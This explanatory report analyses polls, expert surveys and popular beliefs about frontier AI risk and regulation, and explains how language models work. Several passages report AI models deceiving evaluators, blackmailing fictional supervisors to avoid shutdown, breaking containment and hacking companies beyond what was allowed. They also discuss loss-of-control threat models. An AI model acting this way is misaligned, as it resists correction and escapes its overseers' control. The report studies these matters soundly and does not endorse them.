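# Correcting public misconceptions about frontier AI risk and regulation

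## Frontier AI, the risks claimed for it, and what the public thinks

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems companies build on them. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and answer a medical question, whereas an older AI program might only recognise faces. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are familiar examples, and the list changes every few months as developers release better ones.

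Governments are deciding how far to regulate the companies that make these models. Voters, legislators and officials bring to that decision beliefs about what AI is, what it might do and what the law already requires, and some of those beliefs are false. A misconception is a belief that someone holds with some confidence and that a checkable fact contradicts. Misconceptions have to be found before anyone can correct them. There are many opinion polls about AI, several of them large and careful, but they are much better at measuring how people feel about AI than at showing what people have got wrong.

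### The risks

The gravest warnings about frontier AI concern catastrophic risk, the risk of very large harm such as mass casualties or loss of human control over AI systems. Such harm could come from misuse, as when somebody uses a capable model to design a weapon or break into a computer network. Loss of control could happen without a malicious user, if an AI system pursues something its developers never intended and they cannot stop or correct it. Harm could also come from accidents in critical systems, as when an operator hands part of a power grid or a hospital over to a model and nobody catches its mistake in time. Existential risk is the most extreme kind of catastrophic risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

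People disagree most about loss of control. In *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), a report by Washington State's public affairs broadcaster TVW, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that the AI field is trying to build systems far smarter than all humans without knowing how to do it safely. He also cited an AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, which he loosely summarized as showing that the median researcher sees about a 10% chance that the technology kills everyone if its developers carry on.

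TVW also reported that frontier models had disobeyed instructions during testing and had in some cases broken out of containment and hacked real companies. In simulations, models had tried to deceive evaluators or blackmail fictional supervisors who were about to shut them down. The hacking deserves more weight than the blackmail, which took place in scenarios that researchers had staged. Neither comes close to showing that a model could permanently escape human control, but together they make the possibility hard to dismiss.

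Sceptics reply that talk of doomsday distracts from harms AI is causing now, and that it could lead to rules that suit the largest companies and burden their smaller rivals. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks the danger of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown. But he thinks the biggest danger is that a few owners will control the systems through which everyone gets their information.

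### What regulation means here

Regulating frontier AI means placing duties on its developers. A law might require a company to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release, report serious incidents to a public authority, or let outside auditors examine its safety practices. These duties apply to the model regardless of how people later use it. Other AI rules cover a particular use, such as an employer's software for sifting job applications or a police force's face recognition cameras. A person can consistently want strict rules on police cameras and no special duties on developers, or the reverse.

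Governments can also request cooperation from AI developers instead of requiring it. According to TVW, President Trump signed executive orders to limit state regulation of the industry and chose a voluntary partnership in which developers let US intelligence agencies screen frontier models before release. So people who tell a pollster that AI needs more regulation may be thinking of duties for developers, limits on particular uses, or nothing specific.

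### What Americans tell pollsters

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 US adults between 17 and 23 February 2026 (*American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026). When asked about the pace at which artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing, 63% said "too quickly", 19% said "at about the right pace" and 2% said "too slowly", while 16% were not sure.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported that 40% of respondents expected AI to have a negative impact on society over the next 20 years, while 16% expected a positive one. They were a little more hopeful about its impact on themselves (31% negative, 23% positive). Two-thirds had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024, and about six in ten had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly.

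Unfamiliarity with AI does not explain this pessimism very well. About half of the respondents use chatbots. Adults under 50 are twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, yet 48% of those under 30 expected AI to harm society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. Worry has also grown as AI has spread. The share of adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in June 2025, according to earlier Pew surveys cited in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026).

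Several newer polls date from the autumn of 2026, after staff and leaders at the AI companies had begun to warn about the pace of development. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reported that 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", one point above Pew's February figure. The comparison is rough, because Pew let people answer "not sure" and one in six did, whereas almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave one of its three answers. Still, these figures show no sign that the year's news caused a surge in public alarm.

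Most people who want AI to slow down do not want it to end. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) described a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September in which very few respondents wanted to stop AI completely. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. A poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of respondents supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. The two results can both be right, since a conditional pause is much easier to accept than a permanent stop, and the Institute asked specifically about "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI.

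Support for government action is broad too. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults on 9–13 October, two-thirds said the federal government does too little to regulate AI, including 54% of Republicans, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

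*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports more mixed views from a University of Wisconsin-Madison survey. It was published in June 2026, but the 2,519 respondents answered in October 2025, before the Pew survey. Nearly half (48.6%) placed AI in the top two of five levels of risk to society, and only a quarter placed it in the top two levels of benefit. Yet 61.2% at least somewhat supported research that involves AI, and many more respondents disagreed than agreed that creating AI is wrong whatever its benefits.

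### Preferences across countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They asked, "Generally speaking, to what extent do you agree or disagree that AI requires regulation?" The average answer was on the "agree" side of a seven-point scale in every country. Agreement was highest in China, the UK and the US, and lowest in South Africa and India.

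People can agree with a question like that without giving anything up, so the researchers added a conjoint experiment, in which each respondent saw pairs of made-up regulatory proposals and picked one from each pair. The proposals varied in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. The researchers compared how often people chose proposals with and without a given feature to estimate how much that feature swayed the choice.

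Respondents' choices depended most on whether a proposal aimed at safety or innovation. They chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often, a gap about four times as large as those favouring regulation by government over self-regulation by firms and international over national rules. Respondents in all seven countries favoured safety, though in China the difference was too small to rule out chance. The other preferences varied by country. Brazilians leaned slightly towards self-regulation by firms, Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules.

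A Fox News poll of 1,002 registered US voters on 15–18 May 2026 found a much wider gap than those 12 points. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Fox News, 2026) reports that 80% put protecting the public interest first and 19% promoting innovation, a margin of 61 points. The two results point in the same direction, but the samples and the measures differ. Fox News asked voters outright which they would prioritise, while Lundgren and Tallberg measured how much safety swayed a choice that also involved other things. Campaigners who quote the 61 points as the strength of public feeling overlook that the margin partly reflects how starkly the question was put.

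A more important limit for frontier AI is that the cross-national study's proposals all concerned uses of AI, in the workplace, policing and warfare. It is reasonable to guess that the same people would also want testing or reporting duties for developers of general-purpose models, but their views on those proposals don't establish this.

Lundgren and Tallberg found that support for regulation was higher among people who knew more about AI and among those who saw it as a high risk. Left-right ideology and trust in government made no detectable difference. The link with knowledge is a correlation, and knowledge may go along with other things that the researchers did not measure. It is still a reason not to assume that people support regulation because they are confused about AI.

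### What people mean by "AI"

None of the general questions about "AI" was about frontier AI. Pew used to begin its question on how much people had heard about AI with a one-sentence definition that gave recognising speech or pictures as examples. It dropped the definition in 2026, so respondents had to decide for themselves what "AI" meant.

Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) also reports what first came to mind when respondents thought of AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, while 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*. Others thought of images and videos, search engines, or technology in general. Fewer than one respondent in 200 first thought of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own and figure heavily in warnings about loss of control.

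One person can hold several of these pictures at once. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job, and described self-driving trucks running on the interstate around the clock. Then he brought up *The Terminator*. A poll would record him as worried about AI, but his worry covers two technologies that have little to do with each other. Self-driving trucks exist, and the machines in the film do not.

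In the Wisconsin survey, the same respondents rated both "artificial intelligence" and "generative AI", the kind that produces text, images or music. Eom and colleagues found that 48.6% put AI in the top two grades of risk for society and 40.3% put generative AI there. The tables label those grades differently ("mostly" and "very" risky for AI, "very" and "extremely" risky for generative AI), which may explain some of the gap. It probably does not explain all of it, because the two lowest grades have the same labels in both tables, and 21.1% chose them for generative AI against 14.4% for AI.

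Fewer respondents expected large benefits from generative AI than from AI (21.7% against 25.5%), so they did not simply like it better. They seem to have thought it less important overall. The descriptions they read may have contributed, since the one for AI covered self-driving cars, law enforcement, the military and machines that work without human supervision, while the one for generative AI called it a tool. The survey cannot separate the effect of the name from the effect of the description. Either way, respondents were less alarmed by generative AI than by the vaguer term "AI", even though generative AI is closer to frontier AI because it includes chatbots built on frontier models.

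### Why worry is not a mistake

Even if everyone meant the same thing by "AI", a headline figure would not reveal a misconception, because most of these questions measure attitudes. Someone who knows how developers train a frontier model and has read every AI statute in force can answer that AI is advancing too quickly, and so can someone who believes that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database. No fact refutes either answer, and the pollster records them identically. People who are content with the pace also include both those who have studied the matter and those who have hardly thought about it.

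Questions about extinction come closer to asking what people believe is true, and the answers depend greatly on the wording. The table lists two of them with related questions about human control, including one from a Russian online survey of 1,800 adults that Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) reported.

| Poll | What respondents judged | Answer |
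|---|---|---|
| Boston 25 News (AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026) | How important it is that the US government keeps AI under human control | About 80% "extremely" or "very" important |
| Quinnipiac University Poll (released 30 September 2026) | Whether AI as a potential threat to human survival concerns them | 73% concerned |
| Komsomolskaya Pravda (3–6 November 2026) | Whether fears that AI may escape human control are justified or exaggerated | 59% justified, 31% exaggerated |
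| The Pulse of NH (ABC/Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October 2026) | Whether the growth of AI brings a high risk of human extinction | 33% high risk |

The 73% and the 33% come from American polls taken about two weeks apart, but the difference doesn't require anyone to have changed their mind, because a person can be concerned about extinction and still think it unlikely. "High" also has no agreed meaning. One respondent who put the chance of extinction at 10%, the figure that Scher attributed to the median AI researcher, might call that a high risk because of what is at stake. Another might call it low because there is a 90% chance that it won't happen. A newspaper could truthfully report that most Americans fear for human survival, or that most do not see a high risk of extinction, but readers could not tell from either headline whether anybody had a fact wrong.

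Questions about regulation have the same defect. Two-thirds of Americans think the federal government does too little, presumably based on some belief about what it does now, but the poll question did not measure that belief.

Pollsters can detect a misconception only by asking a question that has a right answer. The Wisconsin researchers asked one such question when they asked respondents whether they agreed that an AI connected to the internet will never make things up. Such an AI can make things up, and only 8.6% of respondents agreed that it never would. Nearly a quarter neither agreed nor disagreed.

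## What counts as a misconception and what is a disagreement

8.6% of Wisconsin respondents agreed that an AI connected to the internet never makes things up. This is a misconception, which anyone could disprove with a chatbot. Most arguments about frontier AI are harder to classify. People who fear catastrophe and people who dismiss that fear accuse each other of getting the facts wrong, but the facts often don't settle the disagreement.

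A misconception differs from ignorance, which is the lack of a belief. Many of the Wisconsin respondents who neither agreed nor disagreed probably didn't know. They need information but have no false belief to correct. A difference of values isn't a misconception either. Two people can agree about everything a model can do and still disagree about how much danger to accept in exchange for new medicines. A disputed forecast concerns something that hasn't happened yet, so evidence can make it look more or less likely but cannot yet prove it wrong.

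A misrepresentation is a false public statement about what a text or study says or what happened at an event, whatever the speaker believes or intends. Aaron Scher's summary of the AI Impacts survey is a mild example. Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) points out that the researchers answered a broader question than whether AI will kill everyone. The question also covered a permanent and severe loss of human power, so some of the 10% Scher cited may refer to outcomes in which people survive.

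### A test with three questions

A belief about AI is a misconception if the answer to each of these questions is yes:

1. Is there a fact that somebody could check now, such as the text of a law, the result of a survey or what a model did in a test?
2. Does the belief contradict that fact, on a fair reading of what the person meant?
3. Would informed people on both sides of the argument about AI risk agree that it does?

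The third question stops campaigners from presenting their own conclusions as fact. But it also seems to let a stubborn faction block any correction by refusing to concede. Whether someone is "informed" therefore has to be judged without looking at their conclusions, for example by whether they have read the relevant bill or survey. An investor who opposed SB 1047, California's vetoed AI safety bill of 2024, and an activist who supported it could both read the bill and agree on what it required, but reading it would not settle whether those duties were worth the cost.

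Even so, the test will classify some real errors as disagreements. That is probably better than the reverse, because people who catch a fact-checker ruling on an open question have good reason to distrust the next ruling.

### How far experts disagree

Two common claims about AI risk are that experts agree there is no danger and that experts agree there is grave danger. Both are claims about what experts believe, so researchers can check them with surveys.

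AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its fourth survey in September 2026, from answers collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio.hu, the group invited researchers who had published in 2023 at five leading conferences or in one journal, and analysed 1,580 responses. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of human power was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers put the chance at 10% or more and 26% put it at 25% or more.

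*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" and got a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A year later the median had doubled to 10%, but the mean had risen by only about two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%, which a newspaper could report as a doubling of researchers' fears.

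Only about one in ten of the invited researchers replied in 2024, and AI Impacts thinks the sample has too few from the frontier companies, which now publish less. The results depend heavily on who answers. Organisers put a similar question to the audience before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, and the mean answer was 50.5%, but these people had chosen to attend an event about extinction and were not a representative sample of any wider group.

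*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that survey answers also depend on wording. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, the answer was 2098. The two events sound nearly identical, yet the answers are 56 years apart. A method this sensitive to wording can show that many researchers don't consider the risk of extinction negligible, but it can't establish whether the true risk is 5% or 10%.

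The Forecasting Research Institute defines its questions more tightly. It runs a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the answers from May and June 2026 about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The panel considered a world in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and another in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities:

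| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The 10% in the bottom corner happens to equal AI Impacts' median, but the two figures measure different things. The panel's figure is conditional on rapid progress and covers only events that kill people, including ones that nine-tenths of humanity could survive. AI Impacts' figure isn't conditional on any pace of progress, and it includes futures where nobody dies but people permanently lose control of their affairs.

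The panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster by 2050, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. The public was less worried than either group on this question, with an estimate of 35%.

Researchers at University College London asked AI researchers, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that about 3% of the 3,718 answers named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use and 9% misinformation. Only 1.4% expressed no concern. The rest of the title, "Our survey suggests not", goes too far, because a researcher whose main worry is fraud may also think there is a 10% chance of extinction.

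In a smaller, more recent poll, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in the first days of October 2026, after a month of public warnings from staff at the AI companies. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4% found it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% not at all plausible. Yet 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, so some researchers evidently hold both views.

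"Experts agree there is no danger" is a misconception. Surveys show that many experts are worried, and an informed sceptic can accept this without sharing the worry. "Experts agree there is grave danger" is also a misconception. About half of AI Impacts' respondents put the chance of the worst outcomes below 10%. Asked which pace of development would make them most hopeful about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Someone who thinks even a 5% chance of extinction is grave can fairly say that most of the surveyed researchers see a grave danger, but not that experts agree there is one.

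Famous individuals disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from under 0.01% for Yann LeCun, through 10–20% for neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, to 99.9% for computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The list draws partly on Wikipedia and on PauseAI, a campaign group, and the people on it did not all mean the same thing by "doom". It shows how widely the estimates vary but is weak evidence of where most experts stand.

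### Andreessen's case that the fear is the error

The best-known case that people who fear AI are simply mistaken is *Why AI Will Save the World*, a 2023 essay by the investor Marc Andreessen, published by his venture capital firm a16z. Andreessen called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He argued that living things fight to survive because evolution shaped them to, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. In his view, AI has no goals because it is not alive, and it will no more come to life than a toaster will.

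Andreessen also called the fear unscientific, arguing that those who hold it can't say what would prove them wrong. He said some were true believers in what he called a cult, and others earned a living from raising alarm. But he accepted that AI would help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, and proposed to deal with them by enforcing existing laws and using AI for defence.

The weak point is the step from "not alive" to "no goals". In Point Nine's rejoinder, *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a fellow investor complained about how many questionable assumptions Andreessen's one sentence contained. A chess program isn't alive either, yet it works towards checkmate and counters its opponent's moves. The fear of losing control requires only that a system behave like this in the wider world, whether or not it feels anything. Andreessen could reply that people choose the chess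 program's objective. That is true, but then the question is whether developers can reliably choose the objectives of far more capable systems, which doesn't depend on whether those systems are alive.

His demand for a testable hypothesis is partly fair, because nobody can run an experiment on extinction. But researchers can test whether models deceive their evaluators or get around restrictions, and some models have done both. His own confidence that AI will not destroy the world is no easier to test. Being paid to worry about AI, or investing in it, doesn't make a person wrong.

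### The case that dismissal is the error

Those who expect catastrophe share Scher's premise that the field is trying to build AI far smarter than people without knowing how to do it safely. They think that if such an AI had the wrong aims, it could stop people from correcting it, and humanity would not get a second attempt. On this view, people who dismiss the danger because nothing terrible has happened yet are waiting for evidence that would come too late to use.

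People inside the industry now make this case. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that "No other human activity poses this level of danger", as Axios reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports responses from colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher, who gave no number but described a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss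 of control "in the very near term".

The best objection is to the last steps of the argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates human extinction from the irreversible collapse of civilisation and from permanent disempowerment, and argues that showing permanence takes more evidence than showing serious harm. The hacking and deception seen so far fall well short of that standard. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. That supports a lower estimate, though it depends on governments reacting in time.

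### Three claims that depend on what the speaker means

"AI will probably kill everyone" is a forecast that no present fact contradicts, so it fails the first question of the test. It is a minority opinion, since "probably" means more than 50% and the median researcher gives 10% to a broader set of outcomes. Even Hubinger's figure, as he stated it, doesn't amount to "probably". But a minority opinion about the future is not a misconception. "AI researchers think AI will probably kill everyone" is a misconception, because it misstates a survey result.

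"AI is only a tool its owners control" is correct if it means that AI systems are property, but it is a misconception if it means that developers always control what their systems do. According to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg: Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test, and that the researchers running the test had not known. An optimist can accept this and keep most of their view, because OpenAI did find out afterwards. The claim that owners will always be able to regain control of more capable systems is a disputed forecast.

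"It only predicts the next word" is a fair rough description of how a chatbot produces text, but people mean different things by "only". Some mean that the system has no real intelligence. Experts disagree with each other about that, and one researcher in the London survey complained that the public doesn't realize current AI is "not intelligent" but a set of statistical methods. Others mean that a word predictor could never write working software or break into a network, which is a misconception, because models have done both.

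### Why people rejected the extinction warning in 2023

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new sample to explain their answers. In this sample 31.2% disagreed, and Rethink Priorities sorted their explanations by reason. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports the shares in the table. Each person could give more than one reason. The last column shows the result of applying the test to each reason.

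| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed | Misconception or disagreement? |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | Disagreement about values and about which danger is closer |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | Disputed forecast |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | Mostly a disagreement about when to prepare |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% | Some misconceptions, some forecasts |
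| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | Disagreement about values |
| AI is not intelligent, sentient or autonomous enough | 5.0% | Some misconceptions, some disputes about what harm requires |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | Disagreement, though it concerns the source of the fear more than the risk |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% (two people) | Misconception if it means that software alone can't do serious harm |

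The clearest misconceptions are in the answers about control. One person wrote that AI "will only do as programed". Another thought companies could control exactly what their AI did because they had filtered out illegal and sexual content, although users were already getting around such filters in 2023. But people who trusted governments to regulate AI well were making a forecast, as was the respondent who expected humans always to be able to program AI, at least if that meant they would succeed in making it safe. One person admitted to not fully understanding AI and asked why nobody could just switch off a dangerous computer. That question calls for an answer more than a correction.

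If every answer about control, capability and bodies rested on a misconception, and nobody gave more than one of them, the people who gave these answers would make up 14.4% of those who disagreed, or about 4.5% of everyone surveyed. The real share could be higher, because people who wrote only that AI would not cause extinction may have based that opinion on a false belief, and people don't always know or report their real reasons. Still, the answers are little evidence that most people who disagreed with the statement had misunderstood the technology.

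A true belief about AI can also become a misconception as the technology changes. A respondent wrote in 2023 that AI was "not intelligent enough to actually make its own decisions". That was a reasonable view of the chatbots of the time, but it is much harder to defend about systems that choose their own steps through a long task and have broken into a company while doing so.

### Practitioners and the public in 2026

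A gap between expert and public opinion can look like evidence that the public has the facts wrong. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) compared answers they had collected in 2025 from 76 people who research or develop AI and 212 members of the public. When asked about AI's effect on society now, 83% of the public respondents gave a negative answer, compared with 46% of practitioners. For the long term (about ten years, as the question defined it), the figures were 77% and 51%.

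The sample can't support precise estimates for either group, because Loakman and Lin recruited people through university email lists, industry contacts and social media, and most respondents were European. They also didn't ask about catastrophe, so the gap between the groups doesn't show which one worries more about extinction. About half of the practitioners expected AI to harm society, so pessimism wasn't limited to laypeople.

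Several of the other gaps have little to do with facts. Nine in ten members of the public opposed letting companies train models on publicly available material without explicit consent, compared with 64% of practitioners. Both groups could know how the companies collect their data and still disagree about whether they should. On average, both groups also doubted that AI can think and be conscious. The public doubted it more, so these results don't support the assumption that ordinary people naively credit machines with minds.

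Loakman and Lin conclude that the public needs to become better informed about AI. That may be true, but they did not test what anyone knew. They asked people to rate their own familiarity with AI, and the questions they used to compare the two groups had no agreed right answers. About 30% of their public respondents worked in technology outside AI, and those people's answers did not differ significantly from everyone else's.

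## Mistaken beliefs about how AI systems work

In August 2025, the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults what happens when someone asks a tool like ChatGPT a question. This was closer to a quiz than Loakman and Lin's method, which relied on people's own ratings of their familiarity with AI. The Institute published its full dataset, which the education researcher Punya Mishra (2026) reanalysed in *How do people think AI works?*

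| What respondents thought the AI does | Share |
|---|---|
| Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guesses which words should come next, based on patterns it learned | 28% |
| Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Relies on a human in the background who writes each answer | 6% |

The 28% who chose word-guessing were right. The four shares add up to 100%, so the results list nobody as unsure, and some people who picked the database were probably guessing. A misconception requires some confidence, which the survey didn't measure. The share of Americans who firmly believe the database answer is therefore probably below 45%, by an unknown amount.

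Far more people knew what chatbots do than how AI learned to write. While 86% knew that chatbots write and answer questions in text, only 39% knew that AI learned to write from huge amounts of text. Another 33% thought programmers had written down rules for writing, and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions. Graduates and frequent users were more likely to know how AI learned to write, and the youngest adults did best. Older people tended to think programmers had written rules.

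Using a chatbot doesn't seem to teach people how it produces answers. Among regular users, 27% chose word-guessing and 44% chose the database, almost the same as in the whole sample. That isn't very surprising, since an answer copied from a database looks the same on a screen as one composed on the spot.

Mishra also concludes that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up, but this reads too much into a question about the word "hallucination", the industry's term for a model's false statements. Of the respondents, 51% chose the right meaning, 21% thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the system. A person can catch a chatbot inventing a court case without knowing the term. Far fewer people were mistaken in the Wisconsin survey, which used plain words to ask about AI making things up.

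### How a language model produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that estimates how a piece of text is likely to continue. In *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026), the psychologist Zhicheng Lin outlines how developers make such a model and build a product around it.

The model contains a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which determine how it processes text. It is first trained on text that software has split into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a stretch of this text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

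The measure of error is cross-entropy. For a single token it is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, a model that gave that token a probability of 0.5 has an error of about 0.7, and one that gave it 0.01 has an error of about 4.6. Training reduces the average error over a very large body of text. Nobody writes rules or replies at this stage. The weights end up holding a compressed, imperfect record of patterns in the text, with no list of questions and answers.

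Developers then train the model further to make it useful and to discourage behaviour they don't want. They show it examples of good replies and use people's judgements about which replies are better to adjust the weights again. The weights then stay fixed while people use the model.

When someone asks a question, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. Given "The capital of Australia is", a model might assign "Canberra" a high probability and "Sydney" a lower one. Depending on its settings, the software may always pick the most likely token or sometimes pick a less likely one. Sometimes picking a less likely token is why the same question can get different answers, and it is one way a false answer can appear in the same fluent prose as a true one.

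Tools let an AI system act. The software around the model can treat some of its output as a command to search the web, run a program or send a message, and then feed the result back to the model as more text. An AI agent repeats this cycle many times to complete a task. The belief that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database is therefore understandable, because a chatbot with a search tool does look things up. But the model still writes the reply from the search results, and it can make mistakes when it does.

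### Lin's six misconceptions

Even the right answer in the Searchlight survey can mislead someone who thinks it is a complete explanation. Lin argues that most popular beliefs about language models start from something true and take it too far, and sorts them into six groups.

| Belief | What is true | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It is just autocomplete, or a "stochastic parrot" | The first stage of training teaches next-token prediction | Further training and tools change what the whole system can do |
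| It gives the average of the internet | It learns which continuations are common | It also learns rare ones, and bland replies mostly reflect the developer's choices |
| It just memorises its training text | It can repeat some passages word for word | Most replies recombine patterns from many sources |
| It remembers everything about me, or nothing | Its weights don't change during a chat | The product may keep the conversation, a user profile or logs outside the model |
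| Safety training is a removable filter on a neutral core | Some products do have separate filters | Safety training changes the same weights that hold the model's skills, and the core was never neutral |
| It thinks like a human, or it understands nothing | It performs many tasks well without a human-like mind | Skill doesn't prove that it has feelings or wishes, and their absence doesn't prove a lack of skill |

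The belief that AI is just autocomplete matters most when people judge what AI can do. On a test of up-to-date factual questions, letting GPT-4 draw on retrieved documents improved its accuracy by 32.6% to 49%. The model worked by next-token prediction both with and without the documents. Someone who reasons only from that mechanism can't tell how well the product will perform, let alone what it could do if allowed to run programs.

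The belief about safety training has more truth in it than the table suggests. Lin describes DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Its censorship of political topics is partly in the weights and partly in filters around the official app. Independent groups have removed much of this censorship by retraining or editing the weights, so that the model answers forbidden questions and keeps most of its other abilities. A legislator who worries that users could strip the safeguards from a downloadable model therefore has a reasonable concern, even if "filter" is the wrong word for safety training.

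The last row doesn't fully pass the three-question test for a misconception. Informed people still argue about what understanding is and whether models have any, though Lin treats it as settled that current models lack human-like understanding and consciousness. Facts do contradict two opposite inferences, that a system without understanding can't do the work and that a system which writes warmly must feel warmth.

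Lin's argument is conceptual and doesn't measure how many people hold each belief. Lin finds traces of five of the six beliefs in the AI policies of academic publishers and psychology associations, so laypeople aren't the only ones who make these mistakes. Some of these criticisms are strict. For example, Lin faults the American Psychological Association for warning that whoever runs an AI will probably have access to what users enter, because access depends on the product. That is true, but the warning is still sensible advice for an author about to paste in a confidential manuscript.

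### Machines, tools and companions

Many people are reluctant to say that AI has a mind. Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions* reports that 47% of 353 US adults polled in September 2025 said their main AI assistant probably or definitely has no intentions. The margin of error is 6.8 points, so the poll can't show whether a majority holds this view.

An experiment suggests that these beliefs shift easily in one direction. For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2026), Chen, Kim and colleagues recruited 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI in November 2024. They randomly assigned each person to watch one of three videos or none, with about 117 people in each group. One video explained how a language model generates text, another presented models as tools for particular tasks, and the third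 presented them as possible social companions with intentions of their own. Each ran for less than five minutes, and all three had the same narrator, introduction, conclusion and explanation of how models learn from data.

Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how far they thought language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired. The researchers grouped the capacities statistically.

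| Average rating (1 to 7) | Companion video | All other groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each and did not change the physiological ones. The overall difference persisted when the researchers excluded the five capacities that the video had mentioned, so viewers had also inferred capacities that it had not mentioned. Even so, their average rating for emotional capacities stayed near the bottom of the scale, so the video hardly convinced them that they were dealing with a person.

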